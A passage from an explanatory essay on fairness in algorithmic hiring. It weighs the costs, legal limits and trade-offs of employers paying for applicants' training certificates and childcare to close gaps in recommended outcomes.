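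Fang and colleagues warn that a gap is not by itself evidence of unfair treatment, because one group's rejected members may really be less likely to repay a loan. An employer that ignores experience beyond four years might interview worse candidates, and because its interviews are limited, each applicant who gains one takes another's place. American law also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, according to race or sex, so a change has to apply to everyone. More generally, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that if the gap arises because women do most of the childcare, altering the software may be a poor substitute for providing more childcare.

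### Paying for the training

The employer could instead pay for whatever it recommends. If it covered the fees, the certificate would become the cheapest option for both applicants, at £200 for the first and £600 for the second. The difference between them would shrink from £950 to £400, but the second applicant's cost would be three times the first's, up from 2.4 times, because covering the fees doesn't address the lack of time. Paying for childcare during the course would help more.

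Paying for the certificate would cost the ICO's example company £8.55 million if all 9,500 people it rejects without an interview accepted the offer, or £171,000 if 2% did. If the company could not afford to sponsor everyone, its choice of whom to sponsor could easily repeat the pattern in Jabbari's test on income data, where a program that selected the most promising people advised a larger share of eligible men than of eligible women.

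Employers will also object that they would be training staff for their competitors, since most of the people they sponsored would end up working elsewhere. A public employment service would not have this objection, and it would know more than an employer about who needs help.
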